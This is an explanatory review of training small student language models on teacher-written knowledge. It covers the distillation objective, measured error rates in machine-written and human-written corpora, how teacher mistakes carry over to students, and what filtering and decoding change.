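# Quality gaps in teacher-written training knowledge, and whether they limit how well student models generalise

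## What teacher-written knowledge is and how a student learns from it

Teacher-written knowledge is text that one language model, the teacher, produces so that developers can train another model, the student, on it. The teacher is usually the larger of the two. Distillation is the general name for training a student on a teacher's output. Developers do this because small models are cheap to run, and because people have written and checked too little of the material that such models need. The practice is now routine. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes models that write instructions, dialogues, reasoning traces and whole training corpora for other models.

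QASC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, includes the question "What comes from cows?" The eight choices include pork, rice and corn, and the correct one is "nutritious fluid". In *CRYSTAL*, Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues (2023) use this question to show how a little background knowledge can help. A model they had trained to answer directly chose pork, but a model that first had the statement "Cows produce milk" to work from chose nutritious fluid.

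Suppose a teacher wrote that statement. In the resulting training pair, the input is the question with its choices, followed by the word "Knowledge:", and the output is "Cows produce milk." After training on many such pairs, the student can write its own statements for questions that no teacher has annotated. The pair doesn't include any label for whether the statement is true or useful. "Cows eat grass" is true but wouldn't help with the question, and "Cows lay eggs" is false, yet either would fit the format equally well.

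Short statements like these are one of four common forms. If-then triples are more rigid, each consisting of an event, a relation and an inference. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) collected millions of them from OpenAI's GPT-3, such as "X starts running", so "X gets in shape". A reasoning trace gives the steps before an answer. For example, cows produce milk, and milk is a fluid with nutrients in it, so the answer is nutritious fluid. Documents are the loosest form, such as a textbook chapter on dairy farming with no question attached, and the student learns from them by predicting each next word. The form affects how easy faults are to find. A person can check a triple in seconds, but a chapter contains hundreds of claims, and its choice of subject can also be a fault.

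### The training objective

Write *q* for the question and *k* for the knowledge. A language model assigns a probability to every string it could write, so the teacher defines a distribution *P*<sub>T</sub>(*k* | *q*) over possible statements. The student, whose adjustable parameters are θ, defines its own distribution, *P*<sub>S</sub>(*k* | *q*; θ). Developers sample one or more statements from the teacher for each question, then adjust θ to make the student more likely to write exactly those statements. They minimise

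$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,k)} \log P_S(k \mid q;\theta)$$

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Suppose the student at first gives "Cows" a probability of 0.1, "produce" 0.4 and "milk" 0.5. The statement has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of about 3.9 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.02). If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 1.0. In *RAINIER*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) first trained their commonsense student with this loss, and *CRYSTAL* did the same a year later.

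This may look like rote learning of particular sentences, but the average of the loss has a precise meaning. Cross-entropy is the standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and for a single question it is

$$H(P_T,P_S) = -\sum_{k} P_T(k \mid q)\,\log P_S(k \mid q;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k\sim P_T}\left[-\log P_S(k \mid q;\theta)\right]$$

The sum in the middle runs over every possible string, which is too many to enumerate. Because the sum is weighted by probabilities, it is an average that developers can estimate by sampling. If they draw *k* as often as the teacher would write it, their mean training loss approaches the cross-entropy. West and colleagues state that the two are equal in the limit under pure sampling, which means drawing from the teacher's full distribution with nothing cut off.

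Cross-entropy also splits into two parts: the teacher's own entropy (how varied its output is) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Training cannot change the teacher's entropy, so the loss reaches its minimum only when the two distributions match. Say the teacher answers the cow question with "Cows produce milk" 70% of the time, "Cows are mammals" 20% and "Cows lay eggs" 10%. A student that writes the three at 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected loss of 0.89. The lowest possible value is 0.80, and to reach it the student must write "Cows lay eggs" 10% of the time. The objective therefore rewards fidelity, which is how closely the student reproduces the teacher's behaviour, whether that behaviour is right or wrong.

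Developers often replace pure sampling with nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a share *p*. West and colleagues set *p* at 0.9, and the RAINIER team at 0.5. If each of the three cow statements were a single token, a cutoff of 0.5 would leave only the one about milk. Truncation therefore removes some rare true statements along with some rare mistakes, and the student learns to match a narrower distribution than the one in the equation. The prompt also narrows the distribution, since it usually includes a few examples of the kind of statement developers want.

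### Text or probabilities

A developer with access to the teacher's internals can skip the sampling and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. These probabilities are called soft labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of a cat as an example. The ordinary label is just "cat". A teacher might give cat 0.72, fox 0.20, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.02, which also tells the student what the picture resembles. Similarly, a teacher that has written "Cows produce" might give "milk" 0.80 and "methane" 0.10. Soft labels give the student both probabilities at once, whereas a sampled sentence gives it only one of the words. The student can also learn the probabilities from samples, but only over many draws. A statement that the teacher writes one time in ten will be missing from ten draws about 35% of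 the time.

Companies that sell access to their models often release only the text the models write. In that case, distillation can only be ordinary supervised training on the teacher's sentences.

With unlimited data and a student large enough to copy the teacher exactly, training on soft labels and training on sampled tokens give the same result. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) points out that this equivalence can fail for real students. In its experiments, mixing sampled tokens with soft labels beat soft labels alone, even though soft labels are richer and the mixture left the student further from the teacher during training. The paper's explanation is that sampled tokens reduced exposure bias, which arises because the student continues the teacher's text in training but its own text in use, where an early mistake can spoil everything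 after it. The two methods also differ somewhat in what the student memorises. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student trained on soft labels had memorised about 70% of the examples that a text-trained student memorised.

For the quality of knowledge, a different contrast matters more. Classical distillation adds the teacher's signal to a human label:

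$$L = -\log P_S(y \mid x;\theta) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_S)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is the label a person gave it, and λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. Fang and colleagues note that a biased teacher pulls the student towards wrong targets. The first term counteracts this by using the human label. A teacher-written statement such as "Cows produce milk" usually has no human version, so the first term drops out.

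### Gold and silver knowledge

Gold knowledge is knowledge that people wrote or checked and that researchers treat as the reference standard. Silver knowledge is teacher-written knowledge used as a training target because no gold knowledge exists. The RAINIER paper uses "silver" in this sense for statements taken from GPT-3, explaining that commonsense datasets come with gold answers but usually with no gold statement of the knowledge behind them.

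Part of the reason is that such knowledge is hard to put into words. People answer the cow question by intuition, and several different statements would justify the answer equally well. The larger reason is cost. West and colleagues estimate about $0.06 for a human-written triple and $0.001 for one from GPT-3. People had written about 609,000 triples of this kind, while the machine-written corpus, ATOMIC-10x, has about 6.5 million. It cost roughly $6,000 to make and would have cost around $400,000 at the human rate. Paying people to write whole documents is even less affordable. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated that paying people to write the training sets from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, using wage rates they call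 highly conservative.

Calling a label gold does not guarantee that it is correct. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, had people match phrases in car adverts to entries in the car's feature catalogue. When two people did the same item, they chose exactly the same entries only 52.5% of the time. Annotators sometimes missed an obvious match, such as "Immobiliser" in an advert for a car whose catalogue lists an immobiliser.

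### Three tests of generalisation

A student that gets the cow question right after training on it has shown very little about how well it generalises. Researchers therefore test students on material outside the training set, and how much that material differs from the training set can vary a lot.

The test closest to training uses new questions from a trained task, such as QASC questions that the developers held back. For decades, language researchers usually tested models this way, splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history and cites many models that scored very well on such splits by using shortcuts that failed elsewhere.

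New datasets in the same domain are a harder test. The CRYSTAL team trained its model on ten commonsense datasets, including QASC, and also tested it on fifteen others not used in training. Researchers call the first group seen and the second unseen. The unseen datasets had different authors and question formats but still covered everyday knowledge.

The farthest test moves the student to a new domain, for example from commonsense to medicine or law. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how their student performs outside commonsense. The boundary between domains is a matter of judgement. Hupkes and colleagues found no precise definition of a domain, only the broad idea of texts that differ in topic or style. A dataset about physical objects and a dataset about story endings could count as one domain or two.

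"Unseen" means only that the material was absent from the distillation data. The large amounts of general text used to pretrain the student may have included it. Test material can also reach the student through the teacher, since models can memorise published benchmarks and closely paraphrase them when asked to write training examples. Van Duijn and colleagues count this contamination among the serious risks of synthetic data.

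### What would isolate the effect of quality

People can measure the quality gap between teacher-written and gold knowledge by reading and rating samples of both. Testing whether that gap limits transfer, meaning the student's performance on new datasets and domains, takes an experiment in which one student learns from gold knowledge and another from teacher-written knowledge, with all else equal. Reading the samples is not enough, because a student might be little affected by many faults or might pick up a bad habit from a few.

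The ideal experiment trains two copies of one base model on the same questions, with the same number of statements at about the same length. One copy gets gold statements and the other gets the teacher's. Both are then scored on all three tests against answers that people have checked. Suppose the gold-trained copy scores three points higher on new questions from the trained tasks. If it also scores three points higher in new domains, the poorer knowledge lowers scores, but the loss does not grow with distance from the trained tasks. If the gap widens to eight points in new domains, quality is limiting transfer.

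In practice, comparisons rarely vary only the quality of the training knowledge. West and colleagues compared students trained on human and machine triples, but the machine corpus was also ten times the size, so the effects of quality and quantity can't be separated. A test set labelled by the teacher can also overstate how well the student performs. Ventirozos and colleagues trained a small model only on silver labels, which a Gemini model had written. The student's F1 score was 68.4% on adverts that the same Gemini model had labelled and 55.2% on adverts that people had labelled. (F1 combines the share of the student's finds that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds.) The two test sets also contained different adverts, so Ventirozos and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to label source. About a third of the disagreements they audited between the student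 and the human labels came from errors in the human labels.

The same study gives a hint about transfer. Ventirozos and colleagues compared a student trained only on silver labels with one trained on both human and silver labels. The silver-only student was 6.6 points behind on the most common car features, 2.3 points behind on moderately common ones, and 11.3 points behind on features that had no positive example in training. The gap was largest on that last group, but it did not widen steadily as features became rarer. The silver-only student also had about 11% less training data, and its test labels came from people, while most of the other student's came from Gemini.

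Wording is harder to control. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on model-written reasoning traces with wrong final answers could do better than models fine-tuned on correct traces written by people. The researchers' explanation is that model-written text is closer to what the student would itself produce. Replacing teacher-written text with gold text changes at least two things, correctness and familiarity, which can have opposite effects on what the student learns. The researchers also had a model paraphrase the human solutions, which improved results. An experimenter could do the same so that both sets share a style, or could keep the teacher's text and have people correct only the false statements.

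"All else equal" can mean an equal number of examples or equal spending. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) considers equal spending for preference data, which are pairs of model responses with the better one marked. Its synthetic pairs cost about one cent each for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. Comparing equal numbers of examples is the right way to measure quality, but a developer with a budget has to compare equal spending. At West and colleagues' prices, one gold triple costs as much as sixty from the teacher, so the teacher's text could be the better choice for the same money even if every gold triple were better.

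## How teacher-written knowledge compares with human-written knowledge

Sixty teacher-written triples cost the same as one human-written triple, but whether they are better value depends on how many are sound. To measure soundness, West and colleagues asked people to rate samples from both corpora.

### If-then triples from GPT-3

West and colleagues picked 100 well-formed events from ATOMIC 2020, the human-written corpus, and prompted the largest GPT-3 model with ten at a time. The model continued these lists, writing about 165,000 new events, compared with 6,200 in the human corpus. A smaller GPT-3 model then wrote ten inferences for each event and each of seven relations, such as what person X needed beforehand or how X feels afterwards. Using the largest model for all twelve million inferences would have cost too much. After the researchers deleted duplicates and fragments, about 6.46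 million triples of event, relation and inference remained.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated 3,000 of the teacher's triples and 1,000 of the human ones, with three people rating each triple. A triple counted as accepted if they thought it was often or sometimes true, and as rejected if it seemed farfetched or made no sense. The majority decided, unless someone found the triple too unfamiliar to judge. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

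The raters accepted 78.5% of the triples from the teacher, GPT-3, and 86.8% of the human ones. They rejected 18.7% and 11.3% respectively, and could not judge the rest. Given the sample sizes, the true gap in acceptance is plausibly between about 6 and 11 points. In a smaller check with one rater per triple, acceptance was 79.3% for GPT-3 and 84.0% for the human corpus, a gap of 4.7 points. The weaker teachers GPT-J and T5-11B, which are small enough for researchers to run themselves, each reached about 72% in the main rating.

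Raters would accept about 47 of every sixty teacher triples and reject about 11. One human triple costs the same as those sixty and has an 87% chance of acceptance. In total, the teacher's corpus contains roughly 5.1 million acceptable triples and the human corpus roughly 0.53 million. The teacher's corpus also contains about 1.2 million triples that raters would reject, which is twice the size of the entire human corpus.

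West and colleagues describe two kinds of bad triple that their critic, a classifier trained on human judgements, rejected from the teacher's output. Some have awkward phrasing, where one half makes little sense by itself, as in "PersonX has a fire in the bath". Others have a logical mismatch, where each half makes sense alone but the two do not fit together, such as X being unable to find his shirt and, as a result, wearing a shirt. A reader can spot the first kind from one half alone, but has to compare both halves to spot the second.

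Machine-written text is also often repetitive, so West and colleagues compared the variety of the two corpora. They removed triples until no two with the same event and relation shared much wording. This left 4.38 million of the teacher's triples (about 68%) and 0.56 million of the human-written ones (over 90%). The teacher's corpus is more repetitive, but it still has nearly eight times as many distinct triples.

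The overall count hides large differences between relations. For how a person feels after an event, GPT-3 wrote over a million triples using only about 2,000 different inferences, while people wrote 62,000 triples using about 12,000. For what might prevent an event, GPT-3 wrote 874,000 different inferences, while people wrote 290,000.

The teacher's advantage was larger on entropy, which is higher when text is harder to predict. West and colleagues estimated it by training a copy of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on each corpus, and got 7.80 for the teacher's triples and 1.27 for the human ones. They read this as a sign of richer content. That is probably part of the explanation, but nonsense is also hard to predict, and the teacher's corpus has more of it.

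### Statements written for a question

The raters of ATOMIC-10x judged whether a triple was plausible, but not whether it was useful. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) rated both in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*. They gave GPT-3 a question and five worked examples and had it write up to twenty statements, such as "Cows produce milk." T5-11B then answered the question with each statement in turn, and the researchers used its most confident answer.

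Two language-processing researchers rated statements that T5-11B had relied on, looking only at cases where the statement had changed the answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They took up to 50 cases from each of two datasets, QASC and NumerSense. NumerSense asks for a missing number, such as how many wings a penguin has. The raters found the vast majority of statements grammatical and relevant to the question. They judged 83% factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful, meaning the statement supported a wrong answer or contradicted the right one. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57, somewhat higher than that of West and colleagues' raters.

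At least 11% of the statements were therefore true but did not help, like "Cows eat grass" for the cow question. Still, 95% of the helpful statements that had corrected an answer were factual, while 86% of the harmful ones that had spoiled an answer were not. These percentages come from a small and favourable sample, since T5-11B had already picked the statements that made it most confident. The statements it had passed over were slightly less factual and less helpful.

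QASC allows a comparison with gold knowledge, because each question comes with the two facts its creators used to write it. With no added knowledge, T5-11B answered 48.2% of the development questions correctly. It reached 58.3% with GPT-3's statements and 76.9% with the gold facts. A version already trained on such questions gained less from either source, rising from 81.8% to 84.0% with GPT-3's statements and to 90.1% with the gold facts. GPT-3's statements clearly helped less, but the comparison favours the gold facts, which by design combine to give the answer, while GPT-3 had to guess which facts would be relevant. Much of the gold facts' lead could come from relevance, and the scores do not show how much comes from accuracy.

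### Whole documents

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, reports how often errors appear in documents that a model wrote for pretraining. The method pairs web documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trains a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. The model then turns the original corpus into a larger set of new documents.

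The generator in this case has 3 billion parameters, the same number as the model that later trains on its output, and it learned only from the same corpus. Yang deliberately avoided a separate, stronger teacher to test whether a model could improve without one. The results are therefore weak evidence of the error rates a developer would get from a leading commercial model.

A language model judge sorted 10,000 documents from each source. It marked a document's facts as impossible to check if the document was mostly opinion or was about private or unknown people. The last column below excludes those documents.

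| Documents | Facts not checkable | No error | Factual error | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, generator trained on 10 billion tokens | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, generator trained on 50 billion tokens | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% | 12.7% |

The errors included football transfers that never happened and wrong details about an environmental certificate. The generator trained on five times as much real text made errors in a little over half as many documents as the other generator, but this was still almost five times the rate in real documents. Both generators also repeated themselves more often. In samples of 1,000, about 4% of synthetic documents had a sentence or pattern that kept recurring, compared with 1.8% of real ones.

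These rates are rough. The judge gave one verdict per document, so a page with one mistake counts the same as a page full of inventions. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), the earlier paper on the same method, includes the judge's prompt, which supplies the document but no outside evidence. A judge relying on its own memory will miss plausible mistakes about obscure subjects. The figure for real documents, fewer than one in fifty, seems low for the open web, so the judge probably missed some human errors.

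The judge also did not count every fault as a factual error. The same paper reproduces a synthetic blog post about a much-loved aunt who is saddened by her own death. The judge classified the post's facts as impossible to check because the aunt is a private person, but a student model would still learn from the post as from any other document.

Text looks much better when a strong model writes it from a source. The dissertation also describes grounded generation, in which the model writes from a supplied text instead of from memory. In this case, GPT-4-turbo wrote from fairly simple articles. Yang checked 150 of the generated sentences by hand and found that about half were subjective and the rest were almost always factual. He warns that harder sources, such as research papers, could lead the model to invent more.

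### Facts from newer models

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and models have improved a great deal since. The closest recent equivalents of ATOMIC-10x are collections of encyclopedic facts that researchers have extracted from newer OpenAI models. A program starts with one subject, in these cases the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for facts about him in the form of triples. It then asks about every person, place and thing those triples mention, and so on.

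In 2025, researchers used GPT-4.1 to build a collection of 100 million triples this way. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports that a manual check of 100 triples found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. An automated check of 1,000 triples, using web searches, found 75.5% correct and 19.5% incorrect. The checkers could not judge the rest, mostly because parts of the triples made no sense. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues conclude that the collection is much more accurate than older databases that software extracted from text, but significantly less accurate than databases that people curate.

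A year later the results were much better. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, had GPT-5.1 write 38.4 million triples. The project cost $6,992, which per triple is about a fifth of GPT-3's price. People checked 200 of the triples against evidence from the web and judged 94.5% true and 2.0% false, according to *GPTKB 2.0* (2026). An automated check of 1,000 triples found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. The rest were rated in between, as plausible or implausible.

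The newer model may not account for all of the rise from 75% to 94.5%. The 2025 collection identified things by name alone, so a city called Munich and a film called *Munich* could become a single entry that mixed facts about both. Hu and colleagues gave each entry its own number and a short description to keep such cases apart. Their collection is also smaller, with 1.6 million entries compared with 6.1 million, and may include fewer obscure ones. When their program treated two different names as meaning the same thing, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

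These figures also do not show how much better GPT-5.1 would do on West and colleagues' task, because checkers can look up a fact such as an engineer's birthplace, but not how someone feels after losing a shirt.

Far more claims remain unverified in longer text from newer models. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They split each of 1,000 randomly sampled articles into up to ten claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects. Of the claims about those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. A human annotator rechecked a sample and agreed with most of the model's verdicts.

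Support fell as the subjects became more obscure. In articles one link away from the starting subject, 94.0% of claims were supported, compared with 56.0% in articles six links away. Wikipedia contradicted no more than 2% of claims at any distance. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the reference material runs out. The low contradiction rate does not establish this, because if GPT-5-mini invented a minor official's place of study, Wikipedia would usually have nothing to contradict it, and the claim would count as unsettled. In their follow-up paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski write that the evidence cannot separate little-known facts from plausible inventions.

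The study compared its articles with those of Grokipedia, another AI-written encyclopedia, so the results do not show how a human-written one would fare. Writers who know a subject well also include facts that Wikipedia lacks, so some of their claims would be unsettled too.

### Human-written knowledge as a yardstick

Raters rejected 11.3% of the triples in ATOMIC 2020, the human-written corpus used as the standard for GPT-3's. The human corpus scored about 13 points below perfect on acceptability and about eight points above GPT-3's. An ideal experiment that used ATOMIC 2020 as its gold set would therefore measure only the effect of that eight-point difference, not how a student does with entirely correct knowledge.

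Some of the rejected human triples may have been fine, since the raters made mistakes too. Their raw agreement was 90.5%, but raters often agree by chance when most triples are acceptable. For example, two people who each accepted 80% of triples at random would agree 68% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is why it was only 0.41.

Acceptance is also a weaker standard than truth. Raters were asked to judge from general knowledge, and their instructions defined the "sometimes" option as covering things that are true for some people. One triple on the rating form says that PersonX fails to go home and is grounded as a result. That is reasonable for a teenager but wrong for most adults, and a rater could accept it without making a mistake. Raters would also accept a common misconception if they shared it. The teacher learned from text by people who hold the same misconceptions,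 so it could write such statements often, and this kind of rating would not expose them.

Published writing contains errors even after editors have checked it. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses correction articles, in which publishers admit mistakes, to identify types of error that are characteristic of human writers. It also tests how well language models find errors. The best F1 score for picking out the wrong words was 52%, and real errors were considerably harder to find than ones the researchers had planted. This supports the suspicion that Yang's judge missed errors in real web documents.

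Reference works have gaps as well as errors. In the follow-up to *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski give the example of ten claims from GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the claims and did not settle the other six, but a selected set of other websites supported five of those six. Hu and colleagues estimate that 36.8% of the subjects GPT-5.1 wrote about are missing from Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. For many of those subjects, developers may have no gold knowledge to compare with the model's.

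When a teacher rewrites an existing text, the original can serve as the standard. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) breaks a rewritten medical note into single claims and counts how many follow from the doctor's original. This avoids the problem of obscure subjects because every claim can be checked against the source. However, it measures only faithfulness to that source, so if the doctor wrote down the wrong dose, a rewritten note that repeats the error isn't marked down for it.

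## How a teacher's wrong statements reach the student, and what filtering removes

The training objective rewards a student for reproducing its teacher's text, whether or not the text is true. A student trained on a corpus with 20% wrong statements can still have an error rate above or below 20%. This depends largely on whether the teacher's mistakes are random, varying from one sample to the next, or systematic, recurring in the same way.

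### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

Imagine a teacher that answers each of many questions several times. On 80% of the questions it is right 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are so scattered that no mistake appears twice. On the other 20% it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The share of correct answers in the corpus is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

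A student that learns this distribution exactly and samples its answers from it is also right 56% of the time. If it always gives the likeliest answer instead, it scores 80%, which is 24 points above the corpus it learned from. It gets every question right where the mistakes are scattered, because the right answer has a probability of 60% and each wrong answer has almost none. It gets every question wrong where one mistake repeats, because that mistake is the likeliest answer. The higher score doesn't come from any knowledge beyond the teacher's, since the teacher would also score 80% if it always gave its likeliest answer.

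To reach 80%, the student has to see enough samples to tell which answer is most likely. The table shows the expected score of a student that sees a limited number of samples per question and gives the answer it saw most often, breaking ties at random.

| Samples per question | Right where mistakes are scattered | Right where one mistake repeats | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
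| 5 | 93% | 32% | 81% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 15% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

More samples quickly correct scattered mistakes. On the 20% of questions where the teacher repeats one mistake, more samples make the result worse, because the right answer can be the most common one only by chance, and that becomes less likely as samples accumulate.

Few corpora contain 25 samples per question. West and colleagues asked for ten inferences per event and relation, and many question-answering corpora have just one answer for each question. With so few samples, the student has to pool evidence across similar questions. If the teacher writes one odd inference about someone losing his keys, its sensible inferences about lost wallets and lost phones can outweigh it. Pooling can also spread repeated mistakes. A teacher that always gives the wrong dose for one drug could lead the student to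 a wrong dose for a related drug that the teacher never mentioned.

The example also simplifies what counts as an answer. If the teacher gave the same wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 60%, the mistake would be systematic, but a student that gives the likeliest answer would still be right. In free text, the likeliest sentence can be false even when most of the teacher's output is true, because the teacher may word one true idea in several ways. For example, if a teacher writes "Cows produce milk" 35% of the time, "Cows give milk" 25% and "Cows lay eggs" 40%, its output is true 60% of the time, but its likeliest sentence is "Cows lay eggs".

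### What extra samples can remove

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, worked out the same split exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their teacher applies its own weights, θ<sub>T</sub>, and adds random noise with variance σ<sub>T</sub>² to each response. The true weights are θ*. If the student learns from the average of *k* responses per input, two of their results combine to give its expected squared error on true answers:

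$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert X(\theta_T-\theta^*)\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma_T^2}{k}\,c \;+\; \sigma_\eta^2$$

Here *X* holds the *n* test inputs, *c* is a constant that depends on the training and test inputs, and σ<sub>η</sub>² is noise in the true answers. Only the middle term depends on *k*, the number of responses per input. Suppose the three terms are 4, 16 and 1 when *k* is 1, so the total error is 21. The total falls to 9 with four responses and to 6 with sixteen. It can never fall below 5, of which 4 comes from the teacher's wrong weights.

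Cui and Pei also tested this on a dataset of Boston house prices. They trained 1,000 students at each level of noise in the teacher's predictions, and the students became steadily less accurate as the noise increased. Averaging two responses per input recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Cui and Pei's evidence from language models is thinner. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach the even smaller DistilGPT2 to answer biomedical questions, then scored how similar the student's answers were to reference answers, with a maximum of 1. The student scored 0.319 with one teacher response per question, 0.346 with three and 0.353 with five, or 0.365 in a variant that averaged the five responses. These gains are small, and an answer can resemble the reference while getting the key fact wrong. They also report a fall in "systematic noise", but they use the term for extra variability that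 distillation introduces, not for mistakes that the teacher repeats.

### When closer imitation stops helping

Developers usually follow a student's progress by how well it matches the teacher. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, studied when this measure stops tracking accuracy. Write *t*<sub>0</sub> for the true answer, *t* for the teacher's and *s* for the student's, and let each error *E* be half the average squared difference between two of them. Then

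$$E_{t_0 s} - E_{ts} = E_{t_0 t} + \mathbb{E}\left[(t_0 - t)(t - s)\right]$$

The gap between the student's true error and its imitation error equals the teacher's error plus a term that depends on where the student departs from the teacher. The gap shrinks when those departures point towards the truth. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the gap equals the teacher's error.

Suppose the true answer is 12, the teacher's answer is 10, and error is half the squared difference. A student that answers 7 has an imitation error of 4.5, measured against the teacher's answer, and a true error of 12.5. Training moves its answer to 10, which lowers these errors to 0 and 2. A student that answers 11, perhaps because it has learned something useful from other data, has an imitation error and a true error of 0.5 each. Training moves its answer to 10 as well, which lowers its imitation error to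 0 but raises its true error to 2. A developer who watches only the imitation error will see an improvement.

Hara and Hino analysed small artificial networks in which the true rule includes a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They proved that strengthening this factor has no effect on the student's training or its imitation error, because the factor never appears in the teacher's output. The student's error against the true rule always rises, and it rises faster when that rule is more complex. In their simulations, imitation error ranged from about 0.34 for the smallest students, on the most complex rule, to about 0.09 for larger ones. With the strongest missing factor and the most complex rule, the gap between true error and imitation error was about 0.27 and hardly changed with the student's size. A bigger student therefore does little to fix this kind of fault, and Hara and Hino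 recommend improving the teacher first.

They contrast this with older mathematical models in which the teacher's flaws are random, for example because it varies around the truth, and a well-tuned student can end up more accurate than its teacher. A missing factor differs from a false statement, but both are fixed faults that every sample shares. The networks in this study are far simpler than language models, so the proof shows how a student can imitate its teacher well without being accurate, but it does not predict how large the gap between imitation and accuracy will be in practice.

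### The students of GPT-3's triples

West and colleagues measured how far wrong statements in a corpus carry over to a student. They trained copies of GPT-2 XL on the human-written corpus, on GPT-3's full corpus of triples, and on two versions of GPT-3's corpus that their critic had filtered. They then tested each model on 1,000 pairs of an event and a relation from a held-out part of the human corpus. Three people rated each inference the models wrote, using the same scale as for the corpora.

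| Model | Acceptance of its training corpus | Acceptance of its own inferences | Rejection of its own inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no training on triples | – | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3, the teacher | – | 73.3% | 24.1% |
| Student of the human corpus | 86.8% | 81.5% | 16.3% |
| Student of GPT-3's full corpus | 78.5% | 78.4% | 19.2% |
| Student of the lightly filtered corpus | 91.5% | 82.9% | 14.9% |
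| Student of the strictly filtered corpus | 96.4% | 87.5% | 10.2% |

Strict filtering raised acceptance of the training text by 17.9 points and acceptance of the student's inferences by 9.1 points, about half as much. It also cut the corpus from 6.5 million triples to 2.5 million, so the student's improvement cannot come from having more training text. This is good evidence that wrong statements in the training text had been lowering the students' scores.

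The students also made mistakes that were rare in their training text. Raters rejected only 2.7% of the strictly filtered corpus but 10.2% of the inferences from the student trained on it. Some of these mistakes probably come from GPT-2 XL, which is a weak model. Others may occur because people wrote the test events, while GPT-3 wrote the training events. Cleaning the corpus further would not remove mistakes from either cause.

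With 1,000 inferences per model, a difference of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. The full-corpus student's 3.1-point deficit against the human-corpus student and the lightly filtered student's 1.4-point lead are therefore uncertain. The strictly filtered student's 6-point lead is too large to dismiss as chance, but the comparison is between a filtered machine corpus and an unfiltered human one. West and colleagues also trained a critic on human triples, and keeping the 30% it scored highest raised acceptance from 84% to 90%. They did not train a student on a filtered human corpus, which would have been a fairer comparison.

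The test events were new to the students but came from the same kind of task, so these results concern the nearest of the three tests of generalisation. They show that corpus quality matters there, but not whether the effect grows in new domains.

### Did the student surpass its teacher?

Even the student trained on the full corpus scored 5.1 points above GPT-3, which wrote that corpus. West and colleagues suggest that training may filter out some of GPT-3's mistakes, and that the student may benefit from specialising in one subject.

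The worked example shows why the decoding method, the procedure for choosing a model's words from its probabilities, matters for this claim. A teacher that samples scores 56% and a student that gives its most likely answer scores 80%, although both have the same knowledge. West and colleagues sampled GPT-3's inferences exactly as they had when building the corpus, but do not state how they decoded the students. If they took each student's most likely inference, some or all of the 5.1-point gain could come from decoding. If they sampled from the students in the same way, the gain would be real. A fair test would decode both models by the same method, ideally once by sampling and once by taking the most likely output.

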